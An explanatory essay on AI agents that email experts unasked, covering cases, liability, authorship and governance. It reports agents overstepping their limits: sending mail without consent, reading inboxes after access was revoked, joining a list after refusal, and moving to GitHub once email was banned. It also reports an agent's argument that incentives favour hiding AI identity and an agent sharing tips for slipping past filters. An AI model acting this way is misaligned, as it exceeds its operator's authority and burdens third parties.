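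The same distinction applies to an agent whose operator gave it a mailbox for promotion, as Jack Parnell did with ColonistOne. Authority to do a job normally includes whatever is necessary or incidental to it. Pitching a story to a journalist is part of marketing, but asking an ecologist how to estimate hidden software defects is incidental to marketing only if some of the marketing work depends on the answer, and nobody has shown that any did. The first technical letters therefore probably went beyond what Parnell had authorised. By the time of the later ones, he knew about the emailing and let it go on, which counts as permission even without an order.

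Two other reports from 2026 describe assistants that sent email without permission, though both rest on weak evidence. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) covers one user's claim that ChatGPT wrote to the FBI from a linked Gmail account. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes Instinct, a personal assistant in private testing in San Francisco that reportedly sent emails without consent and kept reading testers' inboxes after they had revoked its access. If that is accurate, withdrawing permission did not remove the assistant's technical ability to use the accounts. Someone who wants an agent to stop writing should therefore disconnect the mailbox and check that the connection is gone.

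### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The documents set aims for training, which a model can fail to meet, but they show what each company considers a mistake.

In the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI wants a model that works on its own for a long time to keep to an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which can cover which smaller goals the model may pursue, which tools it may use, what side effects are acceptable and when it has to stop for approval. The idea fits Zhao's case well, except that nobody had agreed on a scope. Few people who ask for a literature search think to tell the model not to email anyone, so a lot depends on what the model treats as allowed when its user has set no limits.

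The Model Spec is mainly about what a model owes to OpenAI, the businesses that build on OpenAI's models, and users. But under its rules, instructions in text that reaches a model through a tool, such as an expert's emailed reply, have no authority by default.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which calls the people whose instructions Claude should act on "principals". Anthropic wants Claude to treat everyone else it deals with decently and with care, but without acting on their behalf. If Claude negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but need not represent that side's interests. The standards Anthropic lists for a conscientious professional include staying within the scope of what one has been asked and authorised to do, and not harming or deceiving third parties for a principal.

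An expert whom Claude contacts is clearly such a third party. Under these standards, Claude should not pretend to be a person when it writes to her or hide why it is asking. It is less clear that Claude should avoid writing to her at all. Anthropic points out that waiting for human input can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and suggests that Claude look for ways to avoid this, such as putting a question to a human while it keeps working. Anthropic presumably means a human in charge of the task. But if that person is asleep and the agent has a mailbox and a list of professors, it could apply the advice more widely than Anthropic intended and write to the professors instead.

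ColonistOne, which runs on Claude, met the standard for honesty better than the one for scope. In its letters, it apparently described real problems and did not pose as a person. This honesty is consistent with Anthropic's aims but doesn't prove that the constitution caused it, since Parnell's instructions may have required the same thing.

Companies can also build limits into the product, which is more reliable than relying on the model's judgment. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said that some critical tasks, including sending email, would need the user's active supervision. It isn't known whether that safeguard covered the way Zhao's mailbox was connected and failed, or whether OpenAI had recognised the danger in one part of its product but left another part unprotected.

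A recipient can't sue a developer merely because a model didn't follow the developer's published aims. Those aims may still matter in a lawsuit brought on other grounds, because American courts often allow a company's own standards as evidence of what reasonable care would have involved.

### Operators who did not know

Several operators have said they did not know what their agents were sending. Kevin Quinn said this about Velvet Vale, the agent that joined a scholars' mailing list after a refusal. Sarah Roberts, the president of the association that runs the list, replied that Quinn was responsible whatever he had told the agent.

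Roberts's position makes a good deal of sense. The operator started the agent, gets any benefit from it and can turn it off, while a stranger who receives a letter has none of this control. Her rule is also easy to apply, because nobody has to reconstruct what the operator was thinking. Its weakness is that it treats a person who typed "please continue" into a very large company's product the same as someone who built an agent, gave it a mailbox and left it running unattended.

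The opposite view is that people should answer only for what they direct. Traditional agency law partly supports this view, since a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt warns that applying this rule directly to AI would have perverse results. The case against an operator would weaken as the agent became more autonomous, so an operator could escape liability by not paying attention. An operator who read every draft and missed a misleading sentence would be more exposed to liability than one who never looked.

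The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, offers a more workable rule, under which a principal is liable for harm caused by the principal's own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, but only by analogy, and says explicitly that the analysis does not apply agency law directly to AI. Under such a rule, an operator who said "I didn't know" could still be liable if they should have known.

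Zhao looks fairly innocent on that test. A literature search doesn't normally produce requests for data, Zhao was using an ordinary consumer product, and nothing suggests an earlier incident. Parnell chose to give ColonistOne freedom, knew it was emailing people and let it continue for months. If one of its letters had done serious harm, he would have found it much harder to say he had supervised it properly. Quinn falls between them. He may not have known about the emails, but an agent that can join a mailing list by itself needs more watching than he seems to have given it.

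Negligence law normally covers only harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, because their behaviour is so hard to predict and the worst surprises would leave nobody liable. But what people can foresee changes as they learn. In February 2026 Alexander Yue could reasonably be surprised that his agent had written to a philosopher. By the end of October, after reports in Nature, Science and the general press, an operator who connected a mailbox to an agent with an open-ended goal could hardly claim to be surprised.

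Computer systems usually have many makers, and each can blame the others. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to put it right. For an unwanted letter, this would divide liability roughly as follows.

| Party | Before the agent sends the letter | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can train the model to check first, and can make the email tool wait for approval | Can change the default for every user |
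| Operator | Can restrict the mailbox or read drafts | Can apologise, stop the agent and delete replies |
| Contacted expert | Can do almost nothing | Can ignore the letter or refuse |

The developer can do the most to prevent such letters in general, and the operator has the most control over any single letter. In Zhao's case the developer seems more responsible. In ColonistOne's case the operator is more responsible, because Anthropic sold a general tool and Parnell decided how much freedom to give it.

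Operators of public-facing agents have little chance of shifting the blame to the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind other courts and involved a paying customer, but the argument seems unlikely to work better for a hobbyist.

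Most unsolicited letters take a recipient only a few minutes to deal with, and nobody will go to court over that. For the recipient, a responsible operator is one who gives their name, replies to complaints, can explain why the letter was sent and stops the letters. An operator whose system deletes its logs after 30 days, as ColonistOne's does, may be unable to give that explanation even if willing.

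### When an informal opinion creates a legal duty

The legal risk grows once an expert answers, because someone may act on the answer and lose money or come to harm. In most legal systems derived from England's, a person who gives careless advice is liable only if they owed the other person a *duty of care*. A contract creates that duty, but an expert who answers a stranger's email has no contract with the sender.

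The leading English case on advice given without a contract is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was about to spend its own money on behalf of a client, Easipower. The agency had its bank ask Easipower's bankers, Heller & Partners, whether the company was financially sound. Heller replied, without charge, that Easipower was good for its ordinary business. Easipower collapsed, and Hedley Byrne lost more than £17,000.

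The House of Lords decided that careless words can create liability even without a contract, if the speaker has in effect accepted responsibility for them and the listener reasonably relies on them. Lord Reid said that someone who knows that another person is trusting his skill and judgement can refuse to answer, answer while making clear that he accepts no responsibility, or simply answer. If he simply answers, he accepts some responsibility for taking care. Heller won because it had stated in its letter that it gave the information "without responsibility".

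An expert's emailed reply to an agent could fit this rule, since she knows the sender wants her professional judgement. But Lord Reid observed that careful people often give definite opinions on social or informal occasions without the care they would take at work. A three-line answer to an unknown agent looks more like such an informal opinion than like a banker's reference. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords narrowed the rule. The adviser must normally know who will rely on the advice, at least as a member of an identifiable group, and for what kind of transaction. An agent that hides its operator and purpose therefore weakens any claim its operator might bring against the expert.

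American law reaches a similar result through section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which many states follow. It applies when someone acting in their business or profession, or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest, gives false information to guide other people's business decisions. They are liable for the resulting financial loss if they were careless and the others were justified in relying on the information. Only the people it was meant for can recover, and only for the kind of transaction it was meant to influence. The official comments exclude a lawyer's offhand "curbstone opinion" to a friend in the street.

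Judges limited liability in this way because information spreads. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". An agent raises the same worry because it can save an expert's answer in its memory, use it for a thousand different users over the next two years and pass it on to other agents. If the answer is right for 95 percent of those users, it will be wrong for about 50 people the expert has never heard of.

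Section 552 covers only financial loss. Section 311 covers physical injury caused by information given carelessly, and it can protect third parties whom the speaker should expect to be put in danger. It matters more than section 552 for a doctor, an engineer or a chemist.

### Two calls about patients

Doctors often ask one another for quick advice about a patient, a practice known as *curbside consultation*. This is the closest parallel in case law to an agent emailing an expert for an opinion, and American courts have usually protected the doctor who gives the advice.

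In *Reynolds v Decatur Memorial Hospital* (1996), a paediatrician in Illinois had admitted a small boy hurt in a fall at home. She telephoned a neurosurgeon, Thomas Fulbright, and described the boy's condition. He suggested a spinal tap to look for an infection. The boy had a spinal injury that left him paralysed, and his family sued both doctors and the hospital. The appeal court ruled that Fulbright owed the boy no duty, since he had not examined him, treated him or charged a fee, and had only answered a colleague's questions. It added that if every such conversation made a doctor liable, doctors would stop talking to one another and patients would suffer.

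*Warren v Dinter* (2019) had the opposite outcome. Susan Warren went to a clinic in Minnesota with abdominal pain, a fever and a high white blood cell count. The nurse practitioner thought Warren needed to be hospitalized and called the local hospital, which put her through to Richard Dinter, a doctor who handled admissions. According to the nurse practitioner, he told her that Warren didn't need to be admitted. Warren died of sepsis three days later.

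Dinter had never met Warren, just as Fulbright had never met the boy, but the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a doctor can owe a duty to somebody who is not his patient if he could reasonably foresee that she would rely on him and be harmed if he was careless. The court emphasised that this was not a curbside consultation, because Dinter was doing his job under the hospital's procedures and his decision controlled whether Warren got a bed. It did not find that he had been negligent, only that a jury could consider the question. Two dissenting judges feared that the ruling would discourage doctors from giving informal advice.

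The cases come from states with different rules, but their facts also explain much of the difference in outcome. The paediatrician was free to ignore Fulbright's opinion, whereas Dinter effectively made the decision, if the nurse practitioner's account is right.

### An answer applied to an unknown patient

Suppose a small company runs an AI agent as part of a medication app. The agent emails a cardiologist to ask whether the warning against combining two drugs is out of date. It says that it is an AI but doesn't mention a patient. The cardiologist replies, "For most adults, yes. Two large trials found no extra bleeding." The agent saves the note "Cardiologist: warning out of date".

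A month later, a 71-year-old man with failing kidneys asks the app whether he can take both drugs. The agent finds the note and tells him he can. He takes them and has a serious internal bleed.

The man would probably lose a case against the cardiologist. In a state that follows *Reynolds*, he would have to show that she had a doctor–patient relationship with him, and she didn't know he existed. He would have a better argument under *Warren*, since a doctor who answers a question about drugs can foresee that patients may be affected. But anyone who writes a textbook can foresee the same, and courts have been reluctant to hold such writers liable. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide lost their claim against its publisher.

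Even if the cardiologist owed him a duty, he would have to prove that she breached it and that the breach caused the bleed. Her answer was accurate because she limited it to "most adults," and he was an exception. The agent dropped that phrase when it gave him the advice he followed, and it either had information about his kidneys or could have asked for it.

His claim against the company is much stronger. The company invited him to rely on it by offering to answer questions about medication, and it chose a system that reduced a specialist's qualified sentence to five words. Kolt adds that agency law expects more of agents with special skills, which would suggest a higher standard for an agent built to give medical advice than for a general assistant. Kolt warns that large companies might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller firms with fewer resources for safety.

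A few changes to the story would alter the cardiologist's position.

| Change | Likely effect on the cardiologist |
|---|---|
| The agent describes the man's age, kidneys and other medicines, and asks what he should take | Much greater risk, because she is now advising on a particular patient |
| The agent tells her that he will act on her answer without seeing a doctor | Greater risk, because she knows that nobody will check it |
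| A hospital pays her to answer such questions, and staff follow her decision | Greater risk, with facts close to *Warren* |
| The agent says that the man's own doctor will make the decision | Less risk, with facts close to *Reynolds* |
| She writes "safe for everyone", although the drug's label warns about kidney disease | Carelessness is easier to prove, but he still has to show that she owed him a duty |
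| She adds that she is giving general information and can't advise on any patient | Less risk, because relying on it for one patient is less reasonable |

The last change is easy to make but offers less protection than Heller's disclaimer did. Heller's letter concerned money, whereas in the United Kingdom the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents people acting in a business or profession from using a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. A sentence about what the answer covers can still help by showing the reader which uses are reasonable. It works best inside the answer ("for adults with healthy kidneys, yes"), since an agent that summarises an email will probably drop a disclaimer at the bottom.

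No published court decision seems to have dealt with an AI agent that passed an expert's opinion to a stranger, so these are predictions, and they depend on the country and state. A doctor who wants to answer such letters should check whether her insurance covers advice she gives outside her job.

### Blame without control

The public may still blame an expert who would win in court. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in highly automated systems, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. She found that public accounts tended to blame the nearest human operators, although automation had limited what those people could see and do. She calls this a *moral crumple zone* because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple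 zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

The cardiologist has even less control than Elish's pilots and plant operators, who at least had controls in front of them. She can't see the user, the agent's notes or the advice it finally gives. But her name is the most recognisable in the record, and "a cardiologist approved it" is a simpler explanation than how a summary lost three words. The company running the app also has a motive to quote her, because a named specialist's endorsement makes the app look reliable and gives the company someone to blame if it isn't.

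The expert could also be legally liable for the company's share of the damages. Suppose an English court decides that the cardiologist owed the man a duty, was careless, and bears 10 percent of the responsibility for an injury worth £200,000. Because she and the company are both liable for the same injury, he can normally collect the full amount from either of them. If the company has gone bankrupt, or nobody can find out who ran the agent, she or her insurer pays £200,000 and has no realistic chance of recovering the company's £180,000 share. Many American states have limited this rule, so the result there could be quite different.

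Misquotation makes the problem worse. If the app's website says she "confirms the two drugs are safe together", readers will blame her for an opinion she never gave. She may have a claim for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages somebody's reputation. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a changed quotation can be false if the change materially alters the meaning. Dropping "for most adults" from medical advice might well alter the meaning that much.

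Such claims are hard to win when a machine made the mistake. Defamation law often asks what the publisher knew, and Kolt points out that researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows". In 2025, a court in Georgia ruled against the radio host Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. He lost partly because the journalist hadn't believed it. An operator who publishes a false endorsement would be in a weaker position than OpenAI was, because readers are supposed to believe the endorsement. The operator could also have prevented the error by comparing the published sentence with the expert's email. An expert who keeps a copy of her reply can at least show what she said.

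An expert who chooses to reply is still responsible for her answer. She doesn't have to do extensive research, but she should make clear how much she has checked and where her knowledge ends. A sentence like "I haven't followed this since 2022" is quick to write and helps the agent judge how much weight to give the rest. If she later realises that she was wrong, she should write again, especially if somebody could get hurt. The operator shares responsibility for corrections, because they are useful only if the operator still has a working mailbox and the agent can find where it used her answer.

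Some of the people who received ColonistOne's letters tried to break it. Deliberately false answers could harm a blameless patient or customer, even if giving them to an unwelcome machine feels harmless. The law also treats lies much more harshly than carelessness. A person who knowingly gives false information for others to rely on can be liable for fraud, even without a special relationship. An expert who objects to the letter can refuse or not answer.

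### Who gets the credit

The people who sign a research paper usually get credit for its discoveries and answer for its errors. This arrangement is harder to apply when an agent consults experts, because the agent may do most of the work, an outside expert may supply the decisive idea, and the operator may do very little.

The philosopher Neil Levy argues that an AI system sometimes contributes enough to count as a co-author. As Huxiu summarises his case, an AI might find a gap in a researcher's argument, raise a serious objection and help improve the idea, and a colleague who did that might well be listed as an author. The usual objection is that an AI can't take responsibility for the paper, but Levy doubts that human authors meet this standard either. Someone who analyses the data may not know every detail of the experiment, and someone who proposed the hypothesis may be unable to check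 the calculations, so they have to trust each other.

Levy's point about expertise is convincing, but journals ask for less accountability than he suggests. Under the widely used criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, an author has to agree to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that somebody investigates questions about any part of it. The author doesn't have to be able to check every part, so a statistician who knows nothing about the laboratory work can still agree to this.

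David Resnik, a bioethicist, and two colleagues argued in Frontiers in Genetics in October 2026 that AI research agents can't answer for their work. They oppose listing today's agents as authors or even calling them scientists. In their view, scientists have obligations to other researchers: to explain their work when questioned, to correct errors and to accept the consequences of misconduct. An AI can follow rules that require these things, but they see too little evidence that it understands moral obligations or can take them on.

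An agent with a lasting memory could meet part of this standard by answering questions about its methods a year later and publishing corrections. But it could do so only while its operator kept paying to run it, and the model behind it might change in the meantime. It also has no career to lose if it turns out to have invented data. Resnik and colleagues therefore seem right about accountability, while Levy is right that an AI can contribute as much as an author does. The two positions conflict only if being named as an author has to mean both that you contributed and that you are accountable.

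The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises academic journals, rules out AI tools as authors because they can't take responsibility for the work and, not being legal entities, can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Human authors may use AI, but they must disclose how they used it and answer for everything in the paper, including the parts an AI produced. Enforcement has become stricter at China National Knowledge Infrastructure, an academic database. MLex's *China's largest academic database bars AI authors, igniting debate over copyright* (2026) reports that it had begun removing papers that named systems such as DeepSeek and Gemini as authors.

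The duty to disclose works less well. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* describes a study by Yi Bu and Yongyuan He of Peking University, who examined over a million papers and the policies of more than 5,000 journals. More than 3,500 of the journals required authors to disclose AI assistance, but most papers with signs of AI use didn't mention it, whether or not the journal had a policy. The method estimates the probability that an AI wrote a text and can't reliably tell whether the AI only corrected the grammar or generated the content, so many of the omissions may be trivial. Even so, an operator who doesn't disclose that an agent did the research and wrote to forty professors runs little risk of discovery.

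The experts who are contacted also deserve credit. The researchers who sent Zhao raw data should get at least a data citation or an acknowledgement, and possibly an invitation to take part in the paper. Someone who spent twenty minutes on a useful answer would normally be thanked in the acknowledgements. The medical editors advise getting written permission from anyone who is thanked, because readers may assume that person endorses the paper's conclusions. An expert who answered an agent could then share the blame for a paper she has never seen.

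Resnik and colleagues also consider a paper that an AI produces almost entirely by itself, while its human owner only reads the result and makes a few suggestions. The AI can't be an author under COPE's rule, and the human hasn't done enough to be one. Resnik and colleagues argue that a person has to contribute substantially during the research and can't just add a name at the end. If the agent consulted an expert who found the central flaw in its argument, she may be the only person who made an important intellectual contribution. She still shouldn't be listed as an author unless she has read the paper and agreed to answer for it.

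## Ways to govern contact with experts

Few people will go to court over an unwanted email, so most limits on emails from AI agents have to take effect earlier, through regulation, software or the recipient's own filters. A batch of emails from December 2025 is a good test of these limits because the agents that sent them identified themselves as AI and didn't ask for money, but still made people angry.

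### The AI Village emails

AI Village is a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives language models computers, Google accounts and a shared goal. On 22 December 2025 the organisers asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, which gave the agents a reason to write to people.

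According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own summary, two agents sent 35 thank-you notes on the first day, and the total reached the hundreds. By Christmas Day the agents had received one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the note that infuriated the programmer Rob Pike. The note named AI Village, told him that he was dealing with an AI system and warned that its conversations were public by default. The agent had found his email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes, which works even when a programmer's profile hides the email address. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop" to the note he received.

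On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents stopped and began preparing contributions to other people's code on GitHub instead, so 37 minutes later the organisers banned that too.

The rule worked at once, but agents in the same project had already sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks that autumn. Most of the emails contained factual errors, and many never arrived because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, conceded that the organisers should probably have changed the agents' instructions sooner.

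These messages were thank-you notes rather than requests for a judgement, but a recipient has to open both kinds, and the same rule would stop both. Under that rule, an agent can reply to an expert but never write first, which makes it about the strictest rule available.

### The duty to say that an AI is writing

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must learn this by the first interaction. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and a breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

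The Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect a few days earlier. It delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but did not change this duty. Within Article 50, it delayed only the obligation to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, giving companies whose systems were already on the market until December 2026 to comply.

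A provider is whoever develops a system and puts it into use under their own name. For agents on iLands, the provider is presumably the platform. A person who builds an agent from a rented model and a mailbox, as Alexander Yue did, may be a provider too. The hardest case is a general assistant that sends email from its user's account, as ChatGPT did for Ying Zhao. The user knows it is an AI, but the recipients don't. Courts have yet to decide whether an assistant built to talk to its user is also "intended to interact directly" with everyone it emails.

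The duty would have changed little in the known cases. The AI Village agents, the iLands agents and Velvet Vale all said they were AIs. It would have helped Julien Danjou, who answered "Elif" once before learning that it was an AI. But the Act doesn't require an agent to say who runs it or how many other people it has written to, which may matter more to an expert.

### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further. It counts a researcher's name, work address and field of study as personal data, even if they appear on a public web page. An operator who collects them needs a legal basis, most likely "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the purpose against the effect on the person. Sending one relevant question would probably pass that test, but sending two thousand speculative ones might not.

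Article 14 of the GDPR covers personal data obtained from a source other than the person concerned. If the operator uses the data to write to that person, the operator must explain in the first message who is responsible, how to reach them, why they have the data, where they found it, and that the person has a right to object. An operator who falls under the GDPR is therefore already legally required to give their name. The expert can then ask for a copy of the data the agent has stored about them, and should normally get it within a month.

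Whether the GDPR applies depends on where the operator is. Jack Parnell runs ColonistOne from England, so the UK's nearly identical version covers his letters wherever they go. The exemption for purely personal or household activity is unlikely to apply, because the agent has the title of Chief Marketing Officer. Operators outside the EU come under the GDPR mainly if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Kevin Quinn, who is in Oklahoma, may therefore have had no obligations under it to the European members of the list that Velvet Vale joined.

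Enforcement is the weak point of regulation, because a regulator with many complaints is unlikely to prioritize a minor case, such as a hobbyist whose agent asked a professor about statistics.

### Where marketing law stops

Anti-spam laws target sales email. In the US, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows unsolicited sales email but requires an honest subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. It applies even to a single email, but only if the email's primary purpose is to promote a product or service.

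The EU's ePrivacy Directive is stricter and generally requires consent for marketing email to individuals, with an exception for existing customers. The UK's rules are similar, except that emails to companies and other corporate bodies, which usually include universities, don't need consent. Senders must still identify themselves and give an address for objections.

| Message from an agent | US anti-spam law | UK and EU marketing rules |
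|---|---|---|
| An offer to write a research brief for $30 | Applies | Apply |
| A learned question, followed by that offer | Applies if selling looks like the main purpose | Apply |
| A plea for a donation to keep the agent running | Probably doesn't apply | Unclear, though UK regulators treat charity fundraising as marketing |
| A question about whether a formula for counting ibex works for software bugs | Doesn't apply | Don't apply |

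None of these rules covers a sincere request for an opinion. If a message presents a sales pitch as research, the UK regulator treats the whole message as marketing, so the rules apply. Countries differ on what counts as marketing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that even an emailed customer-satisfaction survey is advertising, because it helps the company sell.

Many iLands emails are commercial. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists offers to check an article's facts for $20 and to describe surveillance footage for a fee. The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, announced an unsubscribe option in mid-September, about seven weeks after the launch. US law appears to have required one from the first sales email, though a court may have to decide whether the platform or the agent's owner counts as the sender.

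The companies that filter email apply their own definitions of spam, some of which are broader than the law's. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* compares two. Spamhaus, whose blocklists many mail providers use, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, whatever its content. M3AAWG, an industry group that fights messaging abuse, focuses on deception, such as lookalike domains and tricks that make bulk mail look personal. The article calls the AI Village emails textbook spam under Spamhaus's definition and debatable under M3AAWG's.

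Even the first definition is hard to apply to well-tailored letters. In Spamhaus's longer wording, a message counts as bulk if it would suit many other recipients equally well. The notes to programmers arguably meet that test, because they would have suited others once the project names were swapped, but a question about Achaz von Hardenberg's own formulas does not. The promotional emails Sloan complained of are somewhere in between, because a model customised each of 500 letters but they all promoted the same project. A definition that relies on similarity will catch fewer emails as models get better at tailoring them.

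### Limits in the agent's software

An operator can write a limit into the agent's instructions or build it into the program around the model. AI Village used instructions. Willison initially thought this a poor solution because the organisers could have switched off the agents' Google accounts. He then realised that the agents had free use of a computer and could register for another mailbox if they lost theirs. An agent with an open browser therefore needs instructions, but a model can fail to follow them, so an operator who wants a firm limit has to restrict both the browser and the mailbox.

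Operators can already restrict the emails an agent sends. Nylas, a company that sells email software to developers, describes three checks that run before a message goes out: a list of permitted recipient domains, a cap on volume, and a mode in which the agent drafts freely but a person confirms every address. The checks are part of the operator's own program, so they hold even if the model misbehaves. Nylas also advises involving a person when an agent writes to any new recipient outside the organisation. This comes from a vendor's documentation, which shows that the controls are available but not how many operators use them.

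InboxAPI, another email service for agents, sets a much lower cap. Each account can have only five outside recipients at a time and can replace one only after five days without contact. At that rate, ColonistOne could have reached about 95 people between 1 June and 3 September, instead of more than 2,100. ColonistOne's own limit of 50 emails a day would have allowed 4,750 in that period. An operator can get around InboxAPI's cap by opening a second account.

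A low cap, averaging one new recipient a day, also gives an agent a reason to search the literature first and write to the person most likely to know the answer. The drawback is that an agent that has already used its five places has to wait to ask an urgent question, unless a person can lift the cap.

Requiring approval before an agent's first message to a stranger would have stopped ChatGPT from writing to Zhao's colleagues, assuming Zhao read the approval prompt. At AI Village, somebody would have had 35 drafts to review on the first day. The requirement might not have stopped ColonistOne's emails, because Parnell knew about them and let them continue.

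The check also has to happen before the agent sends its email. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes an email to the philosopher Toby Ord from "Sam Ellis", which introduced itself as an AI agent and journalist and said that a human operator reviewed its decisions about what to publish. Such a review may protect readers, but it comes after the agent has already used Ord's time.

### Why approval can fail

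Putting a person in charge of each email may not be enough. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, that a person can step in usefully only if they know what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. Companies tend to provide an approval button but neglect these conditions.

Their main evidence comes from a biology laboratory that tested agents on ordinary research tasks. In one, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to stand for the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the error only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

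A letter to an expert can have the same kind of hidden fault. ColonistOne's question about animal counts and software bugs reads well, and an operator might approve it in ten seconds. But nothing in the text shows that software engineers had been using the method for decades, or that a better search would have found their work.

Reading the full record is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. Reading those messages takes about half an hour. They also point out that reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, because people stop looking closely after a long run of good results.

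The report isn't about email, and an unsent email is easier to judge than a data analysis because all of it fits on one screen. But the operator lacks context. An approval screen could show what the agent searched before it decided to ask, how many other people it has asked, and whether this person has refused before. The operator could then distinguish the four-hundredth email from the first, even if both are equally well written.

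Passi and Singh also want organisations to decide in advance who can halt an agent, cancel its access and demand its records. For a hobbyist, one person holds all these powers. It still helps to give recipients that person's name and an address whose messages the agent can't read. When a professor complained to Parnell, ColonistOne replied to the professor about the complaint.

People can blame the wrong company when an agent's email doesn't name its operator. AI Village's emails were signed only "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people who were outraged at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. The main argument against naming operators is that angry recipients may harass them. A role address that a person reads, such as one for complaints, would reduce that risk.

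Operators need to keep records for longer than ColonistOne's 30 days. Nylas keeps its log of agents' email activity for 400 days. Such a log shows what an agent sent and when, but an investigator also needs the model's session transcript to find out why. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. An operator can meet both demands by keeping the record of the agent's actions for a year or more and deleting the experts' own words sooner.

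### What a platform can do

A platform can see when forty of its agents are writing to the same person, even though no single owner can. According to Mint, iLands told Nature that its protections include the underlying models' own safeguards, anti-spam filters and platform rules, and that agents can report bad behaviour. Despite these protections, Jeff Sebo received about 40 emails in a week, some within half an hour of each other, by his count in Koebler's article.

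Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found no instruction from the platform and no human orchestration behind the emails. Even if that is right, iLands had given its agents the ability to email people. Kgomo reports that, according to iLands' documentation, agents can have their own email addresses and contact people if the relevant permissions are switched on.

The unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed appears in the emails, lets a recipient block either one sender or all of iLands. Blocking one sender is little use on a platform with more than 81,000 agents. If Sebo could have blocked all of iLands after the first email, he would have avoided about 39 more. In mid-September, the other measures Tang mentioned were still under review: limits on sending, a way to stop contact, and a check for duplicates across agents.

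The last of these could reduce duplicate questions as well as save time. If ten agents plan to ask Sebo whether an AI needs a body to be conscious, the platform could send him one question and, if he agrees, share his answer with all ten. This would be much better than sending him ten letters, though somebody would have to decide which version of the question to send, and experts might reasonably want to be paid for an answer with ten users.

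The argument for a shared do-not-contact list is that a refusal on iLands has no effect on ColonistOne or on platforms that open later. The US Federal Trade Commission considered a national do-not-email list in 2004 and advised against it, mainly because spammers could use it to find working addresses. That risk matters less for scholars, whose addresses are already public. The operators who cause the least trouble are the most likely to check such a list, so it would work best if email services for agents checked it automatically before sending.

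### Blocking by recipients

Recipients can act on their own. The Association of Internet Researchers bars AI agents from its mailing list, but an agent called Velvet Vale joined after being refused, so enforcing a ban also requires someone to check who is joining.

The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer went further and gave the job to a bot, which blocked Easton's whole domain. The agent had set up that domain correctly, so no technical signal exposed it, and the agent concluded that the bot had based its decision on the text.

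The bot also told the agent what it had done. This was considerate, and it made the agent reconsider five more pitches it was about to send, including one to a Wharton professor. But the agent then published its conclusions as guidance for other agents, including its view that most universities don't yet filter for AI authorship. Blocking at one newsletter may therefore have led agents to send more email to professors.

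Such filters also misjudge some letters written by people. If the error rate is 2 percent, a professor who gets 500 of these letters a month from strangers will lose ten. Those are likely to include letters from people who write in a second language and use a model to correct their English.

One objection to blocking comes from an agent. Schneier published an email from "Tenner", the agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Tenner wrote that websites refuse bots whether or not they declare themselves, so every incentive favours concealment. Several readers agreed in the comments. Schneier added a few wry remarks but didn't take a side.

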